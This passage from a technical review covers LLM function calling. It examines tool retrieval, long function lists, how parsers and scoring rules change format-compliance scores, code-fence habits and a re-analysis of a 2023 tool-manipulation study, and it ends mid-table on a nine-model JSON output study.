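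Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, tested what happens with no selection at all. They took 858 queries from BFCL and padded each function list with random functions from the same benchmark, from about 49 functions (8,000 tokens) up to about 741 (120,000 tokens). They also moved the right function to five different places in the list. A call counted as correct if its syntax tree matched the reference, so values mattered too. On the simplest of the three sets of queries, accuracy varied enormously with length and position:

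| Model | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 22% |
| BitAgent-8B | 92% | 12% |
| Mistral Large | 94% | 0% |

All of these models officially accept up to 128,000 tokens, and at their best they were almost equally accurate. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4o, because Kate and colleagues tested it at fewer lengths and positions to save money.

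The position of the right function mattered most in the longest lists. At 120,000 tokens, ToolACE-8B's accuracy ranged from 28% to 71% depending on position alone. ToolACE-8B, BitAgent-8B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to do better when the function came late in the list, close to the user's request. Granite-3.1-8B did worst when it was in the middle. A developer who has to insert a long list could therefore try putting the retriever's best matches last, but should test whether this helps with their model.

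Long lists of functions can also make a model break the output format. Asked for the area of a triangle, Mistral Large gave the formula and the correct area in prose instead of calling the function. For another query, it shortened `get_prime_factors` to `prime_factors` and described the function instead of calling it. For the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, it wrote more than 3,000 tokens of repeated subtraction. Kate and colleagues used BFCL's prompts unchanged, including the ban on prose, but the ban evidently had little effect on this model when the prompts contained hundreds of function descriptions.

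Most of these models date from 2024. The padding was random, so many of the extra functions were irrelevant to the query. Real software often has several similar functions, which are probably harder to tell apart. The losses are smaller at shorter lengths. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small models 10, 50 or 100 tools, with 500 queries at each size. All three lost about ten percentage points between 10 and 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell 10.2 points from 98.4%.

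### Letting the model search

The 2023 design searches once, with the user's own words, before the model produces any output. Many recent systems instead give the model a search function to find other functions as it works. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) does this for more than 18,000 tools, whose descriptions don't fit into any current model's input. Its agent has one function that finds tools from a text query and another that calls a found tool by name. The model can search again at every step, so it isn't limited to a $\mathcal{D}_g$ chosen at the start. In the robot example, it could search for "move to coordinates" when the user says "drive over to", and try other words if that failed.

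Coding agents have adopted the same idea, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven of them. Claude Code initially hides many of its tools behind a keyword search, and Codex uses BM25 to search its hidden tools. Hermes hides tools only when the descriptions of external tools would take up more than 10% of the model's input limit.

Saving space is a major reason to select tool definitions for each request. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a typical set-up with five services uses about 55,000 tokens on tool definitions before any work begins, while a search usually loads only three to five tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that loading definitions only when needed cut their share of the available input from 40% to under 5%.

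Search quality still limits what the model can do, especially when a task needs several functions and fails if one is missing. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe a search system sold by their company, Arcade. On a public benchmark with 44,453 tools, the system's top ten results included every needed tool for 45.2% of queries, compared with 28.8% for BM25. They also cite a test with 527 tools in which retrieval errors caused nearly half of all failures.

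Selecting functions is difficult partly because a goal often doesn't mention all the functions it requires. Changing an issue in a project tracker, for example, requires one function to find the issue and another to edit it. A retriever that looks for similarity to the goal may well find the editing function and miss the other. In Arcade's own toolkits, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

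Partee and colleagues also ran complete office workflows with OpenAI's Codex. The model's first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions (93%). This is much better than the benchmark result, but the search covered only 100 tools. In the other sessions, the first search missed 24 required calls, only one of them because of a ranking error. In most of the other cases, the model's query didn't cover the tool because the model had split the task into the wrong parts or left one out. Letting the model write the query therefore replaces some retrieval errors with planning errors.

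Searching for tools didn't make the workflows more successful. Codex completed 276 of the 327 sessions with search and 273 with all 100 tools listed from the start. Search reduced Codex's input tokens by 17% overall, but each search adds a round in which the model processes the conversation again. Workflows with one search typically used 28% less input than with the full list, while those with three used 32% more. In Claude Code the reduction was 40%, but not all of it came from search, because the system also kept very long tool results out of the conversation.

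Where the software puts a newly found function also affects the cost. Providers can store their computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and reuse it, which makes those tokens cheaper. OpenAI therefore adds newly found tools at the end of the conversation. The 2023 template has its function slot near the top, so selecting different functions prevents the provider from reusing its computation for most of the prompt.

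Retrieval isn't worth the trouble when there are only a few functions. Anthropic advises that loading everything at once is usually faster with fewer than about ten tools, and Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list stays cheaper up to about 25 to 28. Anthropic also says in its documentation that Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has more than 30 to 50, and GitHub warns of wrong choices with "several dozen." These are vendors' rules of thumb, and the right number also depends on how similar the functions are. A robot with six functions should have all six in its prompt, so a request like "drive over to (20, 30)" needs no retrieval.

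## What counts as obeying the format

A model's reply may be unusable even when the prompt contains the right functions, and researchers disagree about which replies to count as failures. The same set of replies can have a compliance rate near 0% or well above 50%, depending on which program parses them.

### Four tests

Suppose the robot's software expects one JSON object with a function name and arguments. A reply can then face four tests, in this order:

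1. It *parses* if the whole reply is valid JSON.
2. It *fits the schema* if the prompt lists the function, every required argument is present, there are no extra arguments, and each value has the declared type.
3. It *executes* if the software can run the call without getting an error back.
4. It is the *right call* if running it does what the user asked for. Benchmarks usually check this by comparing the call with a reference answer.

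| Output for the goal "(20, 30)" | Parses | Fits the schema | Executes | Right call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "move_to", "arguments": {"x": 20, "y": 30}` | No, the last brace is missing | – | – | – |
| `{"name": "move_to", "arguments": {"x": 20}}` | Yes | No, `y` is missing | – | – |
| `{"name": "move_to", "arguments": {"x": 20, "y": 3000}}` | Yes | Yes | No, the point is outside the room | – |
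| `{"name": "move_to", "arguments": {"x": 30, "y": 20}}` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the robot goes to the wrong place |
| `{"name": "move_to", "arguments": {"x": 20, "y": 30}}` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can check whether a reply parses and matches the schema before the robot moves, since it needs only the reply and the function list. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a grammar, can guarantee at most that the reply passes these two checks. Execution also depends on the state of the world, so even the correct call fails if the robot's battery is flat.

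An action can fail an early test and still be correct. If the model writes `"x": "20"`, with the number as a string, the call breaks the schema, but many programs would convert the string to a number and the robot would arrive at the right place.

Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSCAN*, divide the errors more finely. They gave 13 models 150 requests, such as film searches and patent queries, and sorted the errors into seven categories. Most of their categories correspond to one of the four tests:

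| Category | Example | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | A reply that the parser can't read | Parses |
| Incorrect function name | A function that isn't in the list | Fits the schema |
| Incorrect argument name | `releasestart` instead of `startyear` | Fits the schema |
| Incorrect argument type | The string `"True"` instead of the truth value `True` | Fits the schema |
| Incorrect argument value | Jokes about the workplace instead of food | Right call (or schema, if a required argument is missing) |
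| Insufficient calls | Looking up a film but not where to stream it | Right call |
| Repeated calls | The same call again, with the same arguments | None, if the program checks each call separately |

The most common problem was that models made too few calls, which checking each call individually can't detect. A good format score is therefore weak evidence that a model completes its tasks. Mixtral-8x22B avoided format errors in 99% of its calls but completed only 40% of the tasks, while a GPT-4 version from early 2024 avoided them in all its calls and completed 73%. These models are old, and the software reported format and schema errors to them so they could retry.

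### How the scoring rule changes the result

An evaluator can apply the tests strictly or leniently. Five rules are common:

- **Strict parsing:** the whole reply must be valid JSON.
- **Stripping fences:** the program removes a Markdown fence around the reply, then parses strictly.
- **Searching:** the program looks for a call anywhere in the text.
- **Comparing syntax trees:** the program breaks the call down into its function name, argument names and values, and compares these with a reference. Spacing doesn't matter.
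- **Executing:** the program runs the call and checks for errors.

Here are five invented replies to the robot goal. The last two rules can only be applied to a call, so this example applies them to the first call that the search finds.

| Reply | Strict | Strip fences | Search | Compare trees | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct object alone | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The correct object in a fence | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
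| "This call moves the robot:" and the correct object | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An object alone, with `x` and `y` swapped | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A warning not to send (20000, 30000), written out as a full call, and then the correct object | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **Pass rate** | **40%** | **60%** | **100%** | **60%** | **80%** |

Stripping fences and comparing trees both give 60%, but they accept different sets of replies. Under the search rule, a ban on prose can't improve the score because every reply already passes. A researcher who used that rule might conclude that the ban was useless, even though a robot with a strict parser would ignore three of the five replies. Taking the last call instead of the first would have found the correct one in the fifth reply, but another reply might end with a call the robot should not make.

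The choice of parser can greatly change a model's score. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) used two parsers to score the same 50 outputs from a small model that classifies security logs. The strict parser didn't recognise how the model wrote the label "Threat Type:", so the model scored 0% for naming threats. With a more tolerant parser, it scored 76%. Both parsers recognised the severity label, and the model scored 58% on severity with either.

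The scoring rule can also change which of two methods looks better. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of compressing a model's working memory on 1,119 test problems. With strict answer extraction, one method was ahead by 3.3 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. With a flexible rule that took the last number in the reply as the answer, they got 816 and 818 problems right. The flexible rule can misjudge a reply whose last number is an intermediate result.

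Studies define "strict" differently. *ToolSpec* (2026) counts a Markdown fence as a violation in its measure of strict format adherence, while the "strict" path in a radiology study described below removes fences before parsing. *LLMStructBench* (2026) offers a useful compromise by separately counting replies in which the program had to extract the JSON from surrounding text.

Evaluators who compare syntax trees must also decide how closely values have to match. According to *APIGen* (2024), the tree comparison in BFCL checks function names, required parameters and data types. *UniACE* (2026) has a language model apply a BFCL-style rubric that requires exact name matches and the same number of calls, in any order. This rubric allows some mismatches between strings and integers, so `"x": "20"` might pass, whereas Kokane and colleagues count a string in place of a truth value as an error.

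Executing the call seems closest to real use, but the result can depend on factors unrelated to the model. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) found BFCL's tests on web services brittle because the services were sometimes unavailable or limited the number of calls. Kutschka and Geiger left out BFCL's live categories because the services' responses change over time. A tree comparison gives the same result every time, but it can reject a good alternative, such as driving the robot to (20, 0) and then to (20, 30), which reaches the goal with one more call than the reference.

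### A model that fenced every answer

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct answer is also readable by a program. They used maths problems, whose answers are easy to check, and required a JSON object with a "reasoning" field and an "answer" field. A reply scored only if the answer was correct and the whole reply was valid JSON with both fields.

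The test sets were GSM8K, with 1,319 arithmetic word problems, and MATH, with 5,000 harder problems. Three small open-weight models were tested on both, and GPT-4o only on GSM8K. With no system prompt, every model scored 0%, as expected, since nobody had asked for JSON. The more interesting comparison is between a minimal prompt, which asked for a JSON object with the two keys, and a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten up to three times based on the model's replies.

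| Correct and valid replies | Minimal prompt | Rewritten prompt, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 87.4% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 40.0% |
| MATH, Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 40.2% |
| MATH, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 34.3% |

With the minimal prompt, Gemma put all 1,319 of its GSM8K answers in Markdown fences, and the parser rejected every one. A fallback parser that ignored the format found the right answer in 88.4% of them. GPT-4o also fenced its answers and scored 95.7% with the fallback parser, so this isn't only a weakness of small models. The first rewrite of the prompt, which told Gemma to output "ONLY a raw JSON object" with "no markdown, no code blocks, no extra text", raised its score on a separate validation set from 0% to about 80%.

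The minimal prompt contained a format rule but no ban on other text, so Gemma's fences broke no explicit instruction. The 0% shows how much a ban can matter when the parser is strict, not that the model ignores bans. Galeone and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that no one could have written the fix without first seeing Gemma's replies, since prompts such as the one in *MCPVerse* already forbade text around the JSON. For Gemma and GPT-4o on GSM8K, the rewritten prompt did no better than the fallback parser had done with the old prompt. A few lines of code to strip the fences would probably have achieved nearly the same result.

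With the minimal prompt, only 47.4% of Llama's replies on MATH were valid, and stripping fences would not have fixed the problem. The prompt suggested LaTeX, a notation for formulas that uses many backslashes, and JSON allows only certain characters after a backslash. `\sqrt{3}` therefore makes the whole object invalid. `\frac{1}{2}` is worse in a way, because JSON parsers read `\f` as an invisible control character, so the object parses with a damaged answer. The rewritten prompt asked for plain text such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`, which raised validity to 77.9% and the share of correct and valid replies to 39.0%. Among the valid replies, the share with a correct answer rose from about 18% to 50%, possibly in part because fewer answers were damaged in parsing.

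Rewriting a prompt is not always reliable. In two of Qwen's five runs on MATH, the model wrote too many backslashes for the parser to recognise the answer, and its score fell almost to zero. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the prompt for Llama on GSM8K, the mean score was 61.0% instead of 84.2%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%.

### Broken output without a fence problem

The answers to maths problems are short. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLAR*, asked models for much longer JSON objects, templates for radiology reports that could run to more than 13,000 tokens. They examined 409 raw outputs from models that they ran locally. Their strict path removed fences and reasoning traces before parsing, and it accepted 294 outputs (71.9%). They sorted the other 115 by cause:

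| Cause | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Truncation, with closing brackets missing at the end | 78 |
| The model abandoned one JSON object and started another | 17 |
| Extra closing brackets after a complete object | 17 |
| Other invalid syntax, such as a stray comma | 3 |

In most of these failures, the models were already writing JSON but didn't finish it, so a ban on prose would not have prevented them. Many of the models had got stuck in repetition. One list contained 1,719 values, of which only six were different. Duplicates made up 5.0% of list values in outputs that parsed normally and 80.7% in outputs that needed repair. Hu and colleagues think repetition often made the output so long that it hit a limit, though they point out that the correlation doesn't prove this for every case.

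The parser's error messages were unreliable for identifying the cause. If a model started a new object in the middle of a string, the parser reported an invalid control character. A developer who read only that message might look for an encoding bug.

Hu and colleagues repaired many of the broken outputs by cutting off the incomplete end and keeping the finished parts. This only loses some fields from a template, but with a list of robot actions it could make the robot stop halfway through a plan, perhaps with its arm raised in a doorway, so rejecting a truncated list of actions is safer.

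### Can a parser simply strip the fence?

Forbidding code fences may be unnecessary in some settings because a program can remove them, but this reasoning doesn't hold in every setting.

Someone has to write code to remove the fence, and a developer who sees no fences in testing may not bother. Lee and Kang (2026) found in *LatentMD* that such tests can mislead. They asked models for Markdown documents, using both prompts built from templates and 248 requests from public logs of real conversations, and counted how often a model put its whole reply in a fence without being told to.

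| Whole reply in a fence | Template prompts | Real requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.8% | 8.9% |

The newer models in the table put code fences around their output far more often for real requests than for template prompts, and the two older models did so far more often for template prompts. A rate measured on test prompts can therefore be too high or too low for real requests. The real requests were for documents and had no system prompt, so the percentages may be quite different for function calls. But a developer who has tested only with invented goals should expect some fences in responses to real users.

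The argument also assumes that the program can find where the fence ends. This is difficult if the content also contains fences, because the opening and closing marks are the same three backticks. In one of Lee and Kang's examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a four-slide presentation as a Markdown file. The model fenced both the whole file and the C code inside it. The first inner closing fence ended the outer block, so a standard extractor returned only about half of the presentation. In the main tests, when inner and outer fences collided like this, even the best of three extractors failed to recover the intended code in 99.8% of replies.

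JSON mostly avoids this problem because its opening and closing brackets differ. All 16 models Lee and Kang tested produced valid JSON in every test, at every nesting depth. The end of the fence is therefore easy to find for the robot's call. An action that writes a Markdown file is riskier because its text may contain backticks, and a program that cuts at the next three backticks would truncate the call. The program can avoid this by removing only the first and last lines of the reply.

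The text inside the fence may also be unusable. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a word game with small models that run on a phone, describes replies in which the model translated the JSON keys along with the content, writing "palabra" where the program expected "word". Such a reply parses once the fence is removed but doesn't fit the schema.

Fences can also slow generation. *ToolSpec* speeds up function calling by using the schema to guess the next tokens, and its speed gains had a correlation of about 0.90 with how strictly models kept to the format. Its measure of strictness covers prose and broken JSON as well as fences, so the effect of fences alone is unclear.

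For a short JSON call, the argument is largely right, as long as the program removes only a fence around the whole reply and then parses strictly. Forbidding fences in the prompt is still worthwhile, but it doesn't replace the code that removes them. In the word game, most early replies had fences, and about 20–30% still did after the developer added "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt.

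## What the system prompt added in the 2023 experiments

In a May 2023 study, Xu and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without their system prompt. Their results give some idea of how many failures such a prompt can fix, though the models they tested are long out of date.

The benchmark has eight tasks, each with 70 to 120 test goals. The weather and cat-picture tasks need one call per goal. Home Search and Trip Booking need several calls, and Google Sheets often needs reasoning about where a value sits in a table. The other three are the household simulator VirtualHome, the online shop WebShop and the robot arm in Tabletop. For most tasks, the software runs the model's calls and checks the outcome. But the main score for VirtualHome is the overlap between the model's actions and a reference solution, and the main score for WebShop is a reward for buying a suitable product.

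Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three open models, LLaMA-30B, StarCoder and CodeGen-16B. In the baseline, each model received only the goal and the function documentation. They then added the system prompt, three demonstrations and fine-tuning (further training on goals paired with the right calls), each alone and in every combination. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, and they never ran Tabletop without demonstrations.

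### How much a perfect ban on prose could fix

For the weather task, Xu and colleagues sorted the baseline failures by type:

| Share of 100 weather requests | GPT-4 | LLaMA | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | 0% | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Wrong arguments | 14% | 32% | 23% | 63% |
| Non-executable output | 5% | 7% | 23% | 0% |
| All failures | 19% | 61% | 68% | 93% |

All of CodeGen's output was executable, but it still failed most often. The version in the study had extra training on Python code, which may be why it didn't write English. Its problem was wrong values, which an example helps correct more directly than a ban on prose. When Xu and colleagues gave the models a hand-picked demonstration with the same goal but different values, success on this task rose by up to 45 points.

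A ban on prose that makes every reply executable and changes nothing else can raise the success rate to at most $s + e$, where $s$ is the share of requests that already succeed and $e$ is the share with non-executable output. Using the table's figures for StarCoder, this limit is 32% + 23% = 55%.

The real gain would probably be smaller, since a reply labelled "non-executable" may contain a second error. Of StarCoder's other 77 replies, 32 contained the right call. If its 23 non-executable replies did so at the same rate, a perfect ban would make about 10 more requests succeed, raising success to 42%.

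| Success on the weather task | GPT-4 | LLaMA | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81% | 39% | 32% | 7% |
| Perfect ban, if the rescued replies are as good as the rest | 85% | 42% | 42% | 7% |
| Perfect ban, ceiling | 86% | 46% | 55% | 7% |
| Measured with the whole system prompt | 78% | 50% | 71% | 32% |

All three open models exceeded the ceiling with the prompt, so it must have done more than remove prose. At least 4 of LLaMA's 11 extra points, 16 of StarCoder's 39 and all 25 of CodeGen's came from requests that had previously failed because of a wrong function or arguments.

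It's hard to tell which part of the prompt caused the improvement. The function list can't explain it, because the baseline already included the function documentation. The labels, the placeholder calls or the instruction not to invent functions may have helped. Or the order to write only code may have improved the calls themselves, for instance by making the text look more like a source file. In that case, the order had a larger effect than assumed in the calculation.

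How much a ban on prose could improve the score also depends on the scorer, which on this task ignored prose on the lines around a command. A parser that rejects any extra text would have failed more of the baseline replies, so a ban could have improved the score more.

### The prompt by itself

According to the summary by Xu and colleagues, the system prompt alone improved four tasks for each open model, compared with eight for demonstrations alone and seven for fine-tuning alone. They add that it helped only simple tasks that need relatively few calls. The detailed scores show where these four tasks come from (baseline → with the prompt):

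| Score | GPT-4 | LLaMA | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 81.3 → 78.4 | 39 → 50 | 32 → 71 | 7 → 32 |
| Cat pictures | 97.4 → 94.2 | 49 → 88 | 71 → 91 | 78 → 69 |
| Home Search | 76.6 → 72.7 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Trip Booking | 91.5 → 89.6 | 0 → 0 | 13.3 → 7.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Google Sheets | 5.7 → 28.6 | 0 → 11.4 | 5.9 → 15.9 | 1.4 → 7.1 |
| VirtualHome (overlap) | 8.0 → 8.6 | 0.3 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.9 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
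| WebShop | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

CodeGen improved on only three tasks, because its score on cat pictures fell by nine points. The count of eight for demonstrations also looks too high, since it would have to include Tabletop, which had no baseline to improve on.

The system prompt raised scores on VirtualHome, one of the four tasks, by 0.6 to 2.2 points, but those scores were close to zero. The evidence is only a little stronger on Google Sheets, where CodeGen went from achieving one goal out of 70 to five. The gains on the two single-call tasks were large, up to 39 points, except that CodeGen's score fell on cat pictures.

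Each job ran three times with nearly identical results because random sampling was off, so the agreement between runs is a poor measure of uncertainty. The choice of test goals is a larger source of random variation. With 100 goals and a true success rate of 20%, the measured rate has a standard error of about four percentage points.

On Home Search and Trip Booking, the prompt didn't help LLaMA or CodeGen achieve any additional goals, and StarCoder did slightly worse with it. These tasks need several calls, and Trip Booking fails if some of them are in the wrong order. The printed part of the prompt has no instruction about order.

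With the prompt, GPT-4 lost two to four points on each of the first four tasks but gained 23 on Google Sheets, its largest improvement on any task. Each loss is small enough to be chance, though all four results were losses.

VirtualHome is the only task with a separate score for whether the output could run, which an action-only prompt should improve most directly. With the prompt, LLaMA's share of executable programs fell from 78% to 24%, while overlap with the reference rose from 0.3 to 2.5. Its baseline programs evidently consisted of valid actions that had almost nothing to do with the goal. The other three models gained between one and four points of executability. Judging LLaMA by executability alone would suggest that the prompt did serious harm, although the model's actions became slightly more relevant.

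### The prompt on top of demonstrations

Few developers would use such a prompt without any examples if they had some, so the more practical comparison is between three demonstrations alone and three demonstrations with the system prompt:

| Success | GPT-4 | LLaMA | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 93 → 99 | 78 → 66 | 91 → 92 | 63.7 → 64.2 |
| Cat pictures | 96 → 98 | 84 → 82 | 84 → 91 | 72 → 70 |
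| Home Search | 97 → 98 | 66 → 63 | 82 → 73 | 52 → 45 |
| Trip Booking | 96.7 → 99.2 | 45 → 45.8 | 51.7 → 54.2 | 28.3 → 22.5 |
| Google Sheets | 62.9 → 68.6 | 37.1 → 27.1 | 48 → 50 | 31.5 → 28.6 |

Here the pattern reversed, with GPT-4 improving on all five tasks and LLaMA and CodeGen each getting worse on four. LLaMA's 11-point gain on the weather task became a 12-point loss.

For the open models, the demonstrations and the prompt probably serve much the same purpose. A base model can copy the pattern of three worked examples without a written rule. The extra instructions then add length and some English to a context that is otherwise mostly code. GPT-4, which was trained to follow instructions, may have been able to use both the examples and the instructions.

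Xu and colleagues also took the prompt out of the full system, which has all three techniques. By their count, this hurt no tasks for LLaMA, two for StarCoder and three for CodeGen. Those five losses are small:

| Task hurt by removing the prompt | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, cat pictures | 97 | 96 |
| StarCoder, Google Sheets | 21.2 | 15.7 |
| CodeGen, cat pictures | 99 | 97.9 |
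| CodeGen, Home Search | 82 | 80 |
| CodeGen, Google Sheets | 19.8 | 16.4 |

The difference on cat pictures is about one request in 100. Both Google Sheets scores are near or below 20%, a range in which Xu and colleagues warn that changes may be random fluctuation.

The paper's summary counts only the tasks that got worse without the system prompt. Across the three models and eight tasks (24 comparisons), removing the prompt raised the score in 12, left it unchanged in six and lowered it in six. The summary leaves out one of those six decreases, a drop of 0.6 points for LLaMA on Tabletop. Some of the increases were larger than any decrease. For example, StarCoder rose from 83% to 91% on Home Search.

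WebShop is the worst case for the prompt. LLaMA's score was 19.5 without it and 0 with it. Every time an open model scored above zero on WebShop without the prompt, adding it lowered the score:

| WebShop score | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fine-tuning | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| CodeGen, fine-tuning | 30.3 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA, short demonstrations | 30.6 | 0 |
| CodeGen, short demonstrations | 6.6 | 0 |
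| CodeGen, fine-tuning and short demonstrations | 17.5 | 3.5 |

The prompt may have crowded out useful text, since LLaMA and CodeGen accept only 2,048 tokens and WebShop's web pages are long. WebShop actions, such as `search[text]`, also aren't code in the usual sense, so an instruction to write only code suits them poorly. Sharing one template across all tasks meant less work for the developer, but it apparently lowered performance on WebShop a lot.

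### The combined results

The study is best known for its combined results, in which open models came close to GPT-4 on several tasks. In the table below, the first number for each open model is its success with fine-tuning alone, and the second is with demonstrations and the system prompt also added. GPT-4 had only the demonstrations and the prompt.

| Success | LLaMA | StarCoder | CodeGen | GPT-4 |
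|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100 / 100 | 95 / 99 | 99 / 97.7 | 99 |
| Cat pictures | 94 / 94 | 98 / 97 | 95.8 / 99 | 98 |
| Home Search | 85 / 87 | 78 / 83 | 78 / 82 | 98 |
| Trip Booking | 87.5 / 85.8 | 85 / 80.8 | 73.3 / 77.5 | 99.2 |
| Google Sheets | 4.3 / 2.9 | 10 / 21.2 | 10 / 19.8 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the success on the first four tasks, and the May paper credits it with the "heavy lifting". The abstract reports gains of "up to 90%", which matches CodeGen's rise from 7% to 97.7% on the weather task. But fine-tuning alone raised CodeGen to 99%, while the prompt alone raised it to 32%. The workshop version, *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023), reports a maximum gain of 94%, which is larger than any gain in the detailed scores from May.

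The full system isn't the best choice for every task. On Google Sheets, LLaMA scored 37.1% with demonstrations alone and 2.9% with the full system. On Tabletop, its score fell from 34.3% to 7.5%. The prompt can explain at most part of these drops, since LLaMA scored just as badly on both tasks with demonstrations and fine-tuning but no prompt.

Open models performed well and on a par with GPT-4 on only two of the eight tasks, weather and cat pictures. Both tasks required a single call, and the open models had training that GPT-4 didn't have. The claim that open models matched GPT-4 on four tasks also counts WebShop and VirtualHome, where all the models did poorly. On WebShop, GPT-4 scored 0 and the best open model scored 3.5. On VirtualHome, every model's overlap with the reference was around 20%.

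SambaNova released the fine-tuned models, and its page for *LLaMA-30B-toolbench* warns against using that model for anything except generating API calls. A developer who copies the system prompt into an ordinary chat model therefore uses a small part of what produced the published scores.

### Base models and chat models

Xu and colleagues chose their three open models because they performed best among those they tried. None was a chat model. To their surprise, versions trained to follow instructions were no better at calling functions than the base versions. The comparison used three demonstrations per goal. LLaMA-13B, for example, scored 70% on the weather task and 74% on cat pictures, while an instruction-trained version scored 62% and 43%. On the same tasks, Pythia-12B fell from 53% and 65% to 0% and 1% after the training that turned it into the chat model Dolly. A few models improved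 on some tasks after instruction training, such as OPT-30B, which rose from 35% to 48% on cat pictures.

These were early datasets of general instructions that barely resembled the function-calling data developers use now, so the finding probably doesn't apply to current models. A more important limitation for action-only prompts is that the scores in this comparison come from runs without the system prompt. The study never tested its system prompt on an open model with chat training, and GPT-4 was the only instruction-trained model to receive it.

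The system prompt may affect chat models differently. A base model needs the prompt to show that a call should come next, but a chat model's template already marks where the reply starts, so the part of the prompt that raised CodeGen from 7% to 32% without removing any prose might add little. A ban on prose could have more effect, because chat models have learned to explain their answers and are also more likely to follow the ban.

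GPT-4 rarely produced non-executable output on the weather task, so banning such output could not have improved results much. A stricter parser might have left more room for improvement, as one did when GPT-4o put its maths answers in code fences.

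## Why the same prompt works on one model and fails on another

A developer who moves an action-only prompt to a different model changes several things at once. The new model's chat template may have no system role, or its developers may have trained it to write calls in another syntax. Its training data may have included little of the notation the prompt uses. It may also be smaller, or tend to put code in fences. Any of these differences could make a working prompt fail, and the developer can't identify which one is responsible just by comparing the two models.

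### One prompt on nine models

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same instructions. The system prompt contained an instruction to return a single JSON object that matched a schema, with no code fences, prose or explanation, followed by the schema. For each question, the model listed the people, places and other entities mentioned, wrote facts about them, and then answered. Each of these three steps had its own schema, with rules such as a maximum length for each text and a pattern for identifiers. The Python library Pydantic checked the raw reply. If the reply failed, the software sent the error message back and gave the model up to three more attempts.

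The questions came from two public sets, HotpotQA (general knowledge) and FinanceBench (company finances). Of the 3,997 attempts in the main results, 1,126 failed.

| Model | Failed attempts, all questions | Failed attempts, HotpotQA only | Most common failure, with its share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | 64.9% | Code fence (72.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | 21.6% | Code fence (61.2%) |
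| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 16.0% | Copy of the schema (72.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 15.7% | Text too long (64.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | 13.6% | Identifier breaks the pattern (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | 3.6% | Identifier breaks the pattern (85.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.2% | Text too long (76.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | 2.4% | Identifier breaks the pattern (72.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | 1.9% | Identifier breaks the pattern (88.9%) |

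The HotpotQA column is the fairer comparison because all nine models had the same 50 questions. The shares for the last four models come from only 9 to 14 failures each.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini failed about equally often, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mostly returned the format description instead of an object that matched it. Sonnet 4.6 returned correctly structured objects that contained too much text. A developer who switched between these two models would therefore need a different fix.

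Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped all 475 of its first replies in code fences, although the prompt forbade them. Sonnet 4.6 used none in 502 attempts, and Opus 4.8 used none in 265. The newer Sonnet 5 used them again, so a company's next model can bring back a formatting error that the previous one didn't make.

These habits also depend on the task. Sonnet 5 put 20 of its 82 first replies in code fences when it listed entities and 17 of 82 when it wrote facts, but none when it gave the final answer. GPT-4o copied the schema in 29 of its 70 first replies when it gave the final answer, but never in the other two steps. Testing a prompt on one schema may miss a habit that appears with another.

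Verma then removed the fences and checked what was inside:

| | Fenced replies | Valid once the fence was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 640 | 290 (45.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41 | 37 (90.2%) |
| Both | 681 | 327 (48.0%) |

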